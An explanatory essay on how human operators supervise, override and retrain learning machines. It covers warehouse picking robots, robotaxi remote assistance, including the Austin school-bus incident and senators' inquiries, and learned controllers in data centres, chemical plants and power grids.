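# Human operators and learning machines: how people monitor, correct and retrain the systems they depend on

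## Supervising a machine that learns: roles, control loops and terms

A growing number of machines work without anyone at the controls, but a person is still responsible for how they behave while running. This person, the operator, may watch the machine, advise it or stand ready to take control. For example, an office employee watches robot arms in a distant warehouse, an engineer monitors a power plant from a control room, and a remote worker responds when a driverless taxi meets a blocked road. Older systems followed instructions written by people and stayed the same until somebody rewrote them. Many current systems contain software that developers train on examples, which increasingly include records of the machine's own work and the operator's responses to it. The operator's corrections therefore help shape the next version, which may behave differently from the one the operator is used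 to.

The study of operators is older than learning machines. Thomas Sheridan's *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), an essay from the mid-1980s, traces it to the Second World War, when cockpits, gun sights and radio sets often did not fit the people who used them. Computers later took over much of the handling of controls. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supplied much of the vocabulary for the work left to operators.

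### The six functions of a supervisor

In the simplest arrangement, a person reads displays and moves controls directly. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, placed a computer between the person and the machine. The computer closes a low-level loop by measuring the process, working out a command, sending it and measuring again, with no person involved. The person closes a high-level loop around the computer by setting its goals, monitoring what it reports and stepping in from time to time. This arrangement is called supervisory control.

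Sheridan also split the computer into two parts. One, near the operator, helps with planning and displays information, while the other, near the machine, carries out the task. A slow or low-bandwidth communication link often separates them, which is one reason the machine needs its own control loop. A single operator's station can serve many task computers, which Sheridan described as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots".

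The operator's work has six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Warehousing, one of the new uses Sheridan foresaw, provides an example. A robot arm lifts small goods out of plastic bins, or totes, and drops them into boxes for shipping. Its supervisor plans which orders the arm will fill and which goods it must leave alone, perhaps glass bottles. The supervisor then programs the arm with instructions that specify where the totes arrive, how hard the gripper may pull and how many failed attempts the arm may make before it stops. Once the arm is running, the supervisor monitors it through a camera. If it halts over a tote, the supervisor diagnoses why. The tote may be empty, or the vision software may have detected two overlapping white envelopes as one. The supervisor intervenes by marking the right item on the screen or steering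 the arm by hand for a single pick. After a week of halts over shiny bags, the supervisor learns from experience that a lamp is causing glare, changes the set-up and uses what they learned in the next round of planning.

An intervention is any act by which an operator stops, overrides or corrects the machine while it is running. An intervention in which the operator controls the machine directly for a time is a takeover. Direct control from a distance is called teleoperation.

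In a warehouse, the six functions rarely belong to one person. Plus One Robotics, which sells picking robots with remote human support, calls its operators crew chiefs. In the company's *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, one of them describes seeing a picture of an empty blue tote, clicking "Empty", and watching a live feed from a client's warehouse on a second monitor. The crew chief can handle 20 or more robots from one station. Crew chiefs monitor, diagnose and intervene, while somebody else has done most of the planning and programming. Sheridan did not expect one theory to cover all supervisory work. In *Automation*, he compared the search for a single model of supervision to the search for a single model of "management". He also listed deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, among the ways automation alienates workers.

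### How much the machine may do alone

Designers can involve a person in a machine's work in several ways. With approval before each action, the machine proposes a step and waits for a person to approve it. This suits slow, high-stakes decisions, but it would leave a picking arm idle for much of the day. With supervision and a power to stop, the machine acts without waiting and the person can halt it. Safety then depends on the person noticing trouble in time, and attention tends to fade when trouble is rare. With help on request, nobody has to watch until the software alerts someone.

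Kaipa (2016) built a system of this last type, in which a two-armed robot picked parts from a bin and called a remote person when uncertainty about a part made its perception fail. Warehouse companies have since used the idea commercially. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* describes robots that try one model first, switch to a larger one if the pick fails, and pass the item to a person only if both fail. The company claims that the two models together succeed on more than 99.7% of picks, which would leave fewer than three in a thousand for people to handle.

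Remote intervention is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* estimates that 300,000 interventions would cost about $15 million with on-site staff ($50 each) and $750,000 with remote staff ($2.50 each). It also claims a response time of two to five seconds. These are the vendor's own figures. The scheme still needs reliable robots, because if every response takes five seconds, one person supervising 20 robots can help each of them at most once every 100 seconds, and only by doing nothing else.

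Help on request relies on the software's own estimate of its uncertainty to determine when a person looks, and making requests easier to answer does not remove this weakness. A robot that grips the wrong item with a high confidence score sends no request, so nobody sees the mistake until the customer opens the box.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up a ten-level scale for dividing control of remotely controlled underwater vehicles between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In the condensed version that later writers mostly use, the computer needs the person's approval to act at level 5, while at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 upward the computer acts first,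 and the levels differ in what it reports afterwards.

The scale became popular, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the United States Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the board's reasoning that a mission consists of many changing functions, some running at the same time, and that each can have its own division of labour between person and computer. No single number can describe the warehouse arm, for example, because its software finds objects in the image and chooses a grip without human input, while a person decides whether a tote is empty in doubtful cases and does nearly everything during a takeover.

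Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels do not always run from less to more. A machine can have wide freedom to act but little ability to cope unaided, a dangerous combination that a designer who treats autonomy as one quantity can easily miss. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, had already answered part of this objection by asking which functions to automate as well as how far. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each its own level. This makes the scale better at describing a design on paper, but helps less with a system in which the division of work shifts from one minute to the next. The ten levels are still useful for describing who has the final say on a particular decision, and the Board blamed misreadings of the scale for much of the trouble.

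### What changes when the machine learns

In Sheridan's scheme the sixth function leads back to the second when the person learns something and then reprograms the machine. The instructions were rules such as "if the sensors show this, do that". At MIT in the late 1970s an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by pressing buttons that stored a list of commands. The arm gripped the nut, rotated it half a turn and pulled, and if the resistance was above a set limit it went back and turned again. The operator could read the list and change a line. Such teaching was laborious, and Sheridan noted that for small production runs, teaching an industrial robot each new task had become a costly bottleneck.

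Machine learning replaces much of the list of written instructions with a policy, a learned rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does. Developers start with a mathematical function that has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program alters these values until the function's outputs fit the training data, a stock of examples. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study in which up to 96 robot arms practised tasks such as packaging phones, writes its policy as π(A | o, g). Here o is the current observation, which consists of camera images and the positions of the robot's joints; g is an instruction in ordinary language; and A is a short sequence of movements. The formula gives the probability of each possible sequence, given the observation and the instruction. An operator who dislikes how an arm grips a bag cannot correct the policy by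 editing a line of instructions. Retraining changes the policy by training it further on new data.

Two training methods recur throughout the field. In imitation learning, each example pairs an observation with the action someone took in response, and training makes that action more probable after similar observations. The policy copies whatever the records contain, so their quality matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions itself instead of copying recorded ones. It receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more probable. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the driving software receives rewards or penalties for its actions without putting passengers at risk.

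*Learning from Fleet Experience* distinguishes three sources of recorded actions: demonstrations by people, corrections by experts during operation, and the robots' own successful runs. The first two need a skilled person at the controls. For the third, people still have to mark each run as a success or failure and put the objects back, but they don't have to show the robot what to do.

Such records accumulate in the ordinary work of Robin, an Amazon robotic arm that sorts packages. According to Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it*, the developers at first had to imagine what mistakes the robot would make to create useful examples. Later the system automatically sent images with low confidence scores to human annotators, whose labels went into the training data. Robin still needs new labeled examples because packages keep changing. The Robot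 Report quotes a manager on holiday packaging with pictures of Minions and on crumpled white envelopes lying on top of each other.

At Plus One Robotics, the operator's answer itself serves as the training example. The company's *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop* says that it uses its crew chiefs' responses directly, with no second round of labelling, and calls the result fully automated. Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* differs slightly, saying that the company selects and tags the interventions before it builds them into the next model. In both accounts, the click that gets a robot moving again also becomes material for a policy that other people will train, and the crew chief will see only the change in how the robots behave.

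This changes a role that Sheridan took for granted. Operators still learn from experience, but what they have learned can now alter the machine without first passing through their own judgement. Sheridan's diagrams include a researcher running an experiment, who stands outside the system and can adjust the task, the computer and the operator's training. An engineer who retrains a working fleet can now make much the same adjustments to a system that customers depend on. Researchers had brought supervisory control and machine learning together by 2004, when a workshop produced *Supervisory Control of Learning and Adaptive Systems*, a collection from AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. It includes papers on programming by demonstration and on guiding a reinforcement learner with advice in plain language.

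### A fast loop and a slow loop

Supervision of a learning machine therefore runs at two speeds. In the fast loop, which takes seconds, the machine acts while the operator watches or waits for a request, and intervenes if necessary. Both of Sheridan's loops lie within this fast loop, since the computer repeats its own cycle of measuring and acting many times while a person decides what to do. In the slow loop, which takes days to months, the developers record what happened, retrain the policy, test it and release an update, a new version for the machines in use.

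In the slow loop Waymo describes, a program called the Critic searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving. The company then generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains the driving software on them. The new version drives in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. Waymo puts that version on the road only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that software also does much of the labelling, while human engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. The slow loop, like the fast one, can therefore involve few people.

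The loops connect where records leave the fast loop and where updates enter it. Together they form a feedback loop, in which a system's actions shape the data later used to retrain it. A crew chief who wrongly clicks "Empty" in the fast loop leaves one item in one tote, but if many such clicks enter the training data unchecked, every robot that receives the next version may start to leave items behind.

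### Learning during operation and periodic retraining

A developer can also choose how closely to couple the two loops. With periodic retraining, the policy stays fixed while the machine works, and a tested version replaces it at intervals. With learning during operation, the policy changes as the machine works. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a system close to the second arrangement, in which central computers keep training while the robots work and send updated policies to the fleet. Robots on the same task may run different versions at the same time, so an operator watching two arms on a screen could be seeing two different policies.

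The terms companies use do not show which arrangement they have. Amazon Science calls Robin's cycle "continual learning", but in the steps it describes, people label images and the system is retrained on a larger set of them. Waymo writes that its driver is constantly learning, but its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that before deploying any major safety-relevant software update, the company repeats the analysis it used for its first driverless service, and lists twelve acceptance criteria.

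Judging by developers' own descriptions, the usual practice in safety-critical work today is to retrain periodically and check the system before release. This makes sense because a test result applies only to the version tested. If the parameters change afterwards, the result no longer describes the machine in use. Practical constraints also favor periodic updates. Plus One Robotics, for example, has to fit updates into its customers' schedules, and some of its newer models will not run on its seven-year-old hardware.

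A fixed version also gives the operator something stable to learn. However, until the next release, a fault that the developers have already found stays in every machine, and the operator has to catch it each time it appears.

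## How remote staff assist robotaxi fleets

A robotaxi carries passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. Like many warehouse robots, it gets remote help mostly on request, from staff who may be in another state or on another continent. In remote assistance, unlike teleoperation, staff don't drive the car remotely. They send advice, which the car may accept or reject while it keeps control of the steering and brakes.

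Much of what the public knows about this work is self-reported. It comes from letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who was investigating them. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the letter from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The others came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The longest is by Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations.

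### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car approaches road works where the cones are oddly arranged. The software detects the cones but cannot tell which lane they close. This example comes from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an explanation for the public, and most of the steps that follow come from McNamara's letter.

A Waymo car sends a question to the remote assistance system, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence, because Waymo treats the extra opinion as a safeguard. The system then finds a free agent who has passed the certification test for that kind of question. Tasks range from simple checks, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each agent's account gives access only to the tools that agent is certified to use.

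The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. Depending on the request, the agent answers a question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path. McNamara writes that the answer reaches the car within "a matter of seconds" on average, but gives no exact figure.

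While a request is open, the car keeps driving or holds its position, and its software keeps working on the problem. The car resolves most requests itself before a remote agent answers. If an answer arrives, the software compares it with current conditions. In one Waymo video, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

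The agent then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which comes from another car. The supervisor Sheridan describes follows a process over time and learns how it behaves, whereas a Waymo agent sees a few seconds of a trip and probably has little chance to notice that one car has been having trouble for ten minutes.

### Advice, direct control and continuous watching

Tesla gives its remote operators more control. They also wait for requests, but they can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems and change its destination. If everything else fails, they may drive it themselves at up to 10 mph. They can take over only if the car's software grants access and the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in its letter Tesla says the car must be stationary.

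Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or a first responder to arrive. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes an incident in Austin, Texas, in early 2026, when a Waymo car partway through a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo's staff, got in and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode took less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police reported no serious consequences. Waymo's staff could not have steered the car remotely. A Tesla operator might have cleared the road sooner, but Tesla's rules require staff to try other remedies first, and driving remotely through a panicking crowd has its own dangers.

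Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. McNamara wrote in February that nobody had used this outside training. Waymo has since halted freeway driving in the United States, The Straits Times reported in November 2026 (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

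The line between advising and driving is less clear than the companies suggest. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman calls such staff remote drivers "in a very real sense", though he accepts that they are not full teleoperators. This seems fair when a car follows an agent's path, because the agent has made a decision that a driver would normally make.

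A safety operator watches particular cars, either on board or from a remote desk, and has to notice trouble unprompted. Neither Tesla nor Waymo gives its remote staff this job. Motional typically runs its cars with a supervisor on board, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the companies' replies. In China, regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and later loosened the rule, according to a post in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. A safety operator can catch an error that the car has not detected, which an agent waiting for requests cannot do, but each safety operator covers only a few cars.

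### How much delay matters

In February 2026 about half of Waymo's agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. McNamara put the median one-way delay between car and agent at about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. He added that the American centres have the same delay as each other despite being more than 1,000 miles apart, so the network matters more than the distance. Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer, which is also true.

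May Mobility reported a delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds between its cars and remote staff, with a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, and Zoox gave a worst case of 333. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to get from the car to the staff and 80 to get back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Because these numbers mix medians, averages and worst cases, they are of little use for judging which company has the best connection. They do support the complaint from Markey's office that, without a federal standard, each company decides how much delay is safe.

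Delay is a serious problem for remote driving because the driver sees the road late and each correction takes time to reach the car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's speed limit reduces the risk, because a car at 10 mph travels only about four feet in that time.

When a remote agent advises a car, the transmission delay matters much less than the time the agent needs to look and think. At 30 mph a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds but 220 feet in five seconds, so an answer can be out of date even over a perfect connection. The companies therefore rely on the car to check the answer against the scene when it arrives, and to reach a safe stop if the connection fails. Interiano says Aurora requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody responds to its request. McNamara accurately compares Waymo's transmission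 delay to the blink of an eye, but that delay is the smaller part of the wait. He gives no figure for the slowest complete exchanges, from request to answer, which would be more informative.

### What 70 agents for 3,000 cars can show

On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, according to its *Advice, not control*. Its fleet of 3,000 cars was driving over four million miles and giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Human Progress takes the small number of agents as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That may well be true, but a ratio of about 43 cars to one agent cannot prove it.

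Waymo doesn't publish how busy its agents are or how long each request takes. If we assume that agents are busy half the time and that each request takes 30 seconds, one agent would handle 60 requests an hour and 70 agents would handle 4,200. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles every hour, so the agents would handle one request for every 5.7 miles, or nearly two for every ride.

More generally, suppose the fleet drives V miles an hour, each request takes t seconds, and A agents are busy for a share u of their time. Then:

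miles per request = (V × t) / (3,600 × A × u)

Doubling the time per request or halving the share of time that agents are busy doubles the distance between requests. The table changes only these two assumptions and keeps the same 70 agents and mileage.

| Share of time busy | Seconds per request | Requests handled per hour | Miles per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 4,200 | 5.7 |
| 25% | 30 | 2,100 | 11.3 |
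| 50% | 10 | 12,600 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 120 | 1,050 | 22.7 |
| 80% | 10 | 20,160 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 120 | 210 | 113 |

The last two rows have the same ratio of staff to cars, but the amount of help differs almost a hundredfold. A car would get help an average of eight times per ride in one and about once every 11 rides in the other.

McNamara's letter does not settle how many requests the agents handle. He says exchanges typically last only seconds, which suggests a higher number. But Waymo has to staff for its busiest hours and wants quick answers, so its agents are probably idle for a good part of the day. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, senior staff in the United States who deal with collisions, police and towing, which leaves fewer people for ordinary questions. Both of these points suggest a lower number.

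The rate also depends on whether a company counts the requests its cars send or only those its agents handle, and it could truthfully publish either figure. McNamara says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. If the 4,200 requests that agents handle each hour were only a fifth of those sent, the cars would be sending 21,000 an hour, or about one every 1.1 miles.

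Newer staffing figures are hard to find. In July 2026, Waymo's post still gave the February count, although the fleet had kept growing. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported over 3,800 cars in September, and Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) reported 4,000 to 4,500 in October. Lautier's *Robotaxis* reported about 500,000 paid rides a week by September. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty for 4,000 cars, each would cover 57 cars instead of 43. That could reflect better software, busier agents or slower answers.

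Jalopnik also mistook the 70 agents on duty at any one time for the total number Waymo employs. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

### Why the companies withhold how often staff help

Markey asked seven companies how often remote sessions occur and what share of them change the car's driving plan. His office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

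McNamara argued that competitors could use Waymo's figures to work out its engineering progress and plans for growth. He also said the raw number of requests was a poor measure of the driving software, because the cars resolve most requests themselves and the rate per mile has been falling. May Mobility said its rate changes constantly and companies have no common way of measuring it, so publishing it could mislead people. Nuro cited trade secrets, security and privacy. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

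Markey's office objects to the companies promoting their cars as a way to eliminate human error. It argues that if people often help the cars, the cars still depend heavily on human judgement, even when nobody drives them remotely. It finds Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's staff may also drive its cars remotely.

May Mobility's objection has some merit because "a request" can mean many things. That is a reason to agree on definitions, and companies could report requests sent, answers given and answers followed as three separate rates per mile. The competitive argument is harder to judge from outside. It explains why a company would not want to publish its figures in a letter, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator who can protect confidential data.

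Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. It credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Without the total number of interactions, however, these figures show only that the mix changed. If the total had grown fifteenfold, Motional's staff would be helping with about as many obstacles as before.

### A wrong answer in Austin

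All seven companies also assured Markey that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its car would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality or created a safety risk, even if staff were looking at outdated images. An incident in Austin had already tested this kind of assurance.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions on such a road to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school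 bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the vehicle behind it. There was no crash.

Waymo had already updated its software in a recall because cars that stopped for school buses sometimes set off again too early, a fault it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In this case, the car stopped and sent a question to a remote worker, who answered it incorrectly.

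Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw old images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation fits the NTSB's account well. The agent was in Michigan, while Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines. The connection from Michigan is also faster than the one from the Philippines, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove off. A poor view of the bus or haste could explain the mistake, since Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. The NTSB has not yet given a cause.

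It is harder to explain why the car followed the answer. In the video with the cyclist, the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, which gave it grounds to reject the agent's suggestion. In Austin, the car asked because its software was unsure whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The ability to reject advice therefore probably works best against a path that would lead to a collision, and much less well against a wrong answer about what a scene means. This is consistent with McNamara's statement that the car can refuse any guidance it "deems unsafe", since the car cannot refuse guidance whose danger it fails to recognise.

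A single incident does not give an error rate, and five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do better than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Still, the case refutes the claim that the cars will always disregard unsafe advice. It also casts doubt on the idea that asking a person always adds a safeguard, because the car was safe while it waited and the agent's answer sent it past the bus.

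Investigators have not finished. CBS News reported in January that the NTSB's work could take 12 to 14 months, and the agency's account was still preliminary in September. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began examining whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the school-bus incidents came after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. It is unclear how many of the other incidents involved an agent's answer.

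Markey asked the companies about crashes and near-misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo, replying five weeks after the Austin incident, declined to answer and called its incident-level logs confidential. Two weeks after Waymo's reply, the NTSB published the answer that the remote agent had given in the Austin incident.

### What the companies record

The records needed to count such errors exist. According to the companies' letters, Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car and audits them regularly. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the assistance tool, and links the session to that person's user ID. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week. May Mobility adds each proposal to the car's log. Once a session ends, it discards the raw data streamed to its staff, but its recordings of their screens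 should preserve what they saw.

Many of the uses the companies describe for past sessions are meant to improve the staff's performance. Waymo trains agents on playback of real events and coaches them monthly. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain before returning to live work. When May Mobility finds a session that someone could have handled better, it rebuilds the event as a simulation for practice.

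In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's programme against an industry guide to remote assistance. Its auditors spent several days at one of the sites and, according to Waymo, confirmed that the programme's practices followed the guide. Such an audit examines training and procedures, so passing it does not rule out mistakes by individual agents, such as misjudging a school bus a few months later.

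Companies can also use the records to improve their systems. Aurora uses its recordings for "product enhancements" and Nuro for "continuous improvement", which could mean anything from making a button clearer to retraining a policy. Motional says more specifically that path plans reviewed by people, combined with the car's own data about the scene, can become training data that reduces the need for help and spreads what one car has learned across the fleet.

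A path that a person has approved can serve directly as an example for imitation learning. The Austin exchange could too, although the person answered that a school bus's signals were not active when the images showed its lights flashing. Unless somebody corrects that answer before training, it could introduce an error into the next version, as a crew chief's wrong click on "Empty" could.

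## How operators work with learned controllers in plants, data centres and power grids

A robotaxi that gets no answer from remote staff can usually stop and wait, but a data centre has to cool its servers constantly and a chemical plant cannot simply halt. A learned controller at either site therefore needs a substitute that can take over at once, often the conventional control system the site already had. In much of industry that means PID control, which compares a measurement, such as the level of a liquid, with a target and adjusts a valve according to the size of the error, how much error has built up and how fast the error is changing. Engineers can read and adjust the weight of each of these three terms, which they cannot usefully do with the parameters of a neural network.

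Companies usually introduce a learned controller in two stages. At first it only recommends settings, which the operator can apply, change or ignore, while the existing controls keep running the process. Later it sends its settings straight to the equipment, within limits that people have fixed. Operators then watch the process and can switch the controller off, but they no longer approve each action.

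### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the fans, pumps and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres. DeepMind announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill. The centres' managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and the operators asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly at several centres.

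The direct controller works in a five-minute cycle. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards any action in which it has low confidence, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that also meets the safety limits. In simplified form, it solves this problem:

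minimise E(s, a), subject to c₁(s, a) ≤ L₁, c₂(s, a) ≤ L₂, and so on

Here s is the snapshot, a is a combination of settings and E is the predicted energy use. Each c is a quantity, such as a temperature, that must stay within its limit L. One action every five minutes makes 288 a day, which helps explain why nobody wanted to carry them out by hand.

Two separate systems check each action. The cloud software compares it with limits that the data centre's operators have defined. The control system at the site then checks it against its own limits before carrying it out. The second check guards against a fault in the cloud software or a garbled instruction, but neither check catches a danger that both sets of limits omit.

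Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the software's. Control then passes gradually back to the rules that ran the site before, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches to a neutral state without waiting for an operator. Gamble and Gao do not describe what operators see on their screens, so it is unclear whether operators can tell why the software chose an action or see only its effects.

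Google measured efficiency in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling, a standard metric. The improvement over the centres' historical performance grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. This is less than the 40% reported for the advisory system. Gamble and Gao say they kept the direct controller within a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The 30% and 40% figures may also come from different sites and baselines, so the gap between them does not measure how much the narrower range reduced savings.

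Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement over the nine months to more data, as the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to over 80 million. That is plausible, but the change of seasons may also have contributed. The software used winter weather to produce colder water, one of the techniques that impressed an operator. All these figures come from Google.

### A distillation column and a gas plant

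A reinforcement learning system from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, controls part of an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study that includes interviews with plant staff, the plant had tried and failed to automate the two valves involved, so operators adjusted them by hand.

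Yokogawa first trained the policy on a simulator of the plant. Operators then typed the valve settings the policy proposed into the plant's ordinary control system, and the two companies used the results to refine it. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. The current version keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the staff would like to reduce that to 2%.

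During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it but evidently were not sure they were allowed to. Being able to stop the AI protects a plant only if the operator on duty knows when to do it and does not have to ask first.

The staff say that they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if anything goes wrong, and that separate safety instruments protect the plant. But the conventional system could not manage these two valves on its own, so normal operation in Yokkaichi means that people adjust them again, using a skill they now have less chance to practise. At Google, by contrast, written rules take over from the learned controller.

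In a joint announcement with ENEOS Materials after almost a year of tests, Yokogawa (2023) claims that the learned controller used 40% less steam than manual control. The comparison covers the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. One staff member calls the controller 100% reliable, which expresses confidence but is not a measured failure rate.

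A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. Yokogawa (2025) says it again trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. It reports that the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervened manually far less often. These were the vendor's initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Without knowing why operators used to intervene, it is hard to tell whether they had less to correct or were checking less.

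### Power grids stay mostly with advice

Grid operators have been slower to hand over control. One of their cheapest remedies for an overloaded line is to reroute power by changing the grid's topology, meaning which lines are in service and how they connect at substations. The enormous number of possible combinations makes the problem attractive for AI, but Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) found that tools for optimising topology were still used only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms.

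One such tool is in use at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software that recommends topology changes for the same day or the next. It searches for good plans using optimisation rather than a learned policy. Operators see several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, choose one or none, and carry it out themselves. Because they stay in control, they can go back to working out remedies with their simulators if the tool fails.

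TenneT is also a partner in AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's three ways of dividing work between operators and AI. In the first, the AI gathers information and may propose decisions, but only the operator acts. In the second, both can observe, decide and act, so each has to track what the other is doing. In the third, the operator combines simple functions that the AI carries out alone, and after a fault the system must return to a lower level of automation that gives the operator finer manual control. GridOptions offers only the first, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that TenneT should not go further until the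 tool has proved reliable.

*RL2Grid* (2025), a simulated test for grid controllers, divides the work differently from the plants by letting the learned policy act only when the load on a line rises above a safety threshold. Below that threshold, a fixed rule does nothing or returns the grid to its original topology. The policy is therefore idle most of the time, but when it does act, the grid is already under strain and an error could do the most damage.

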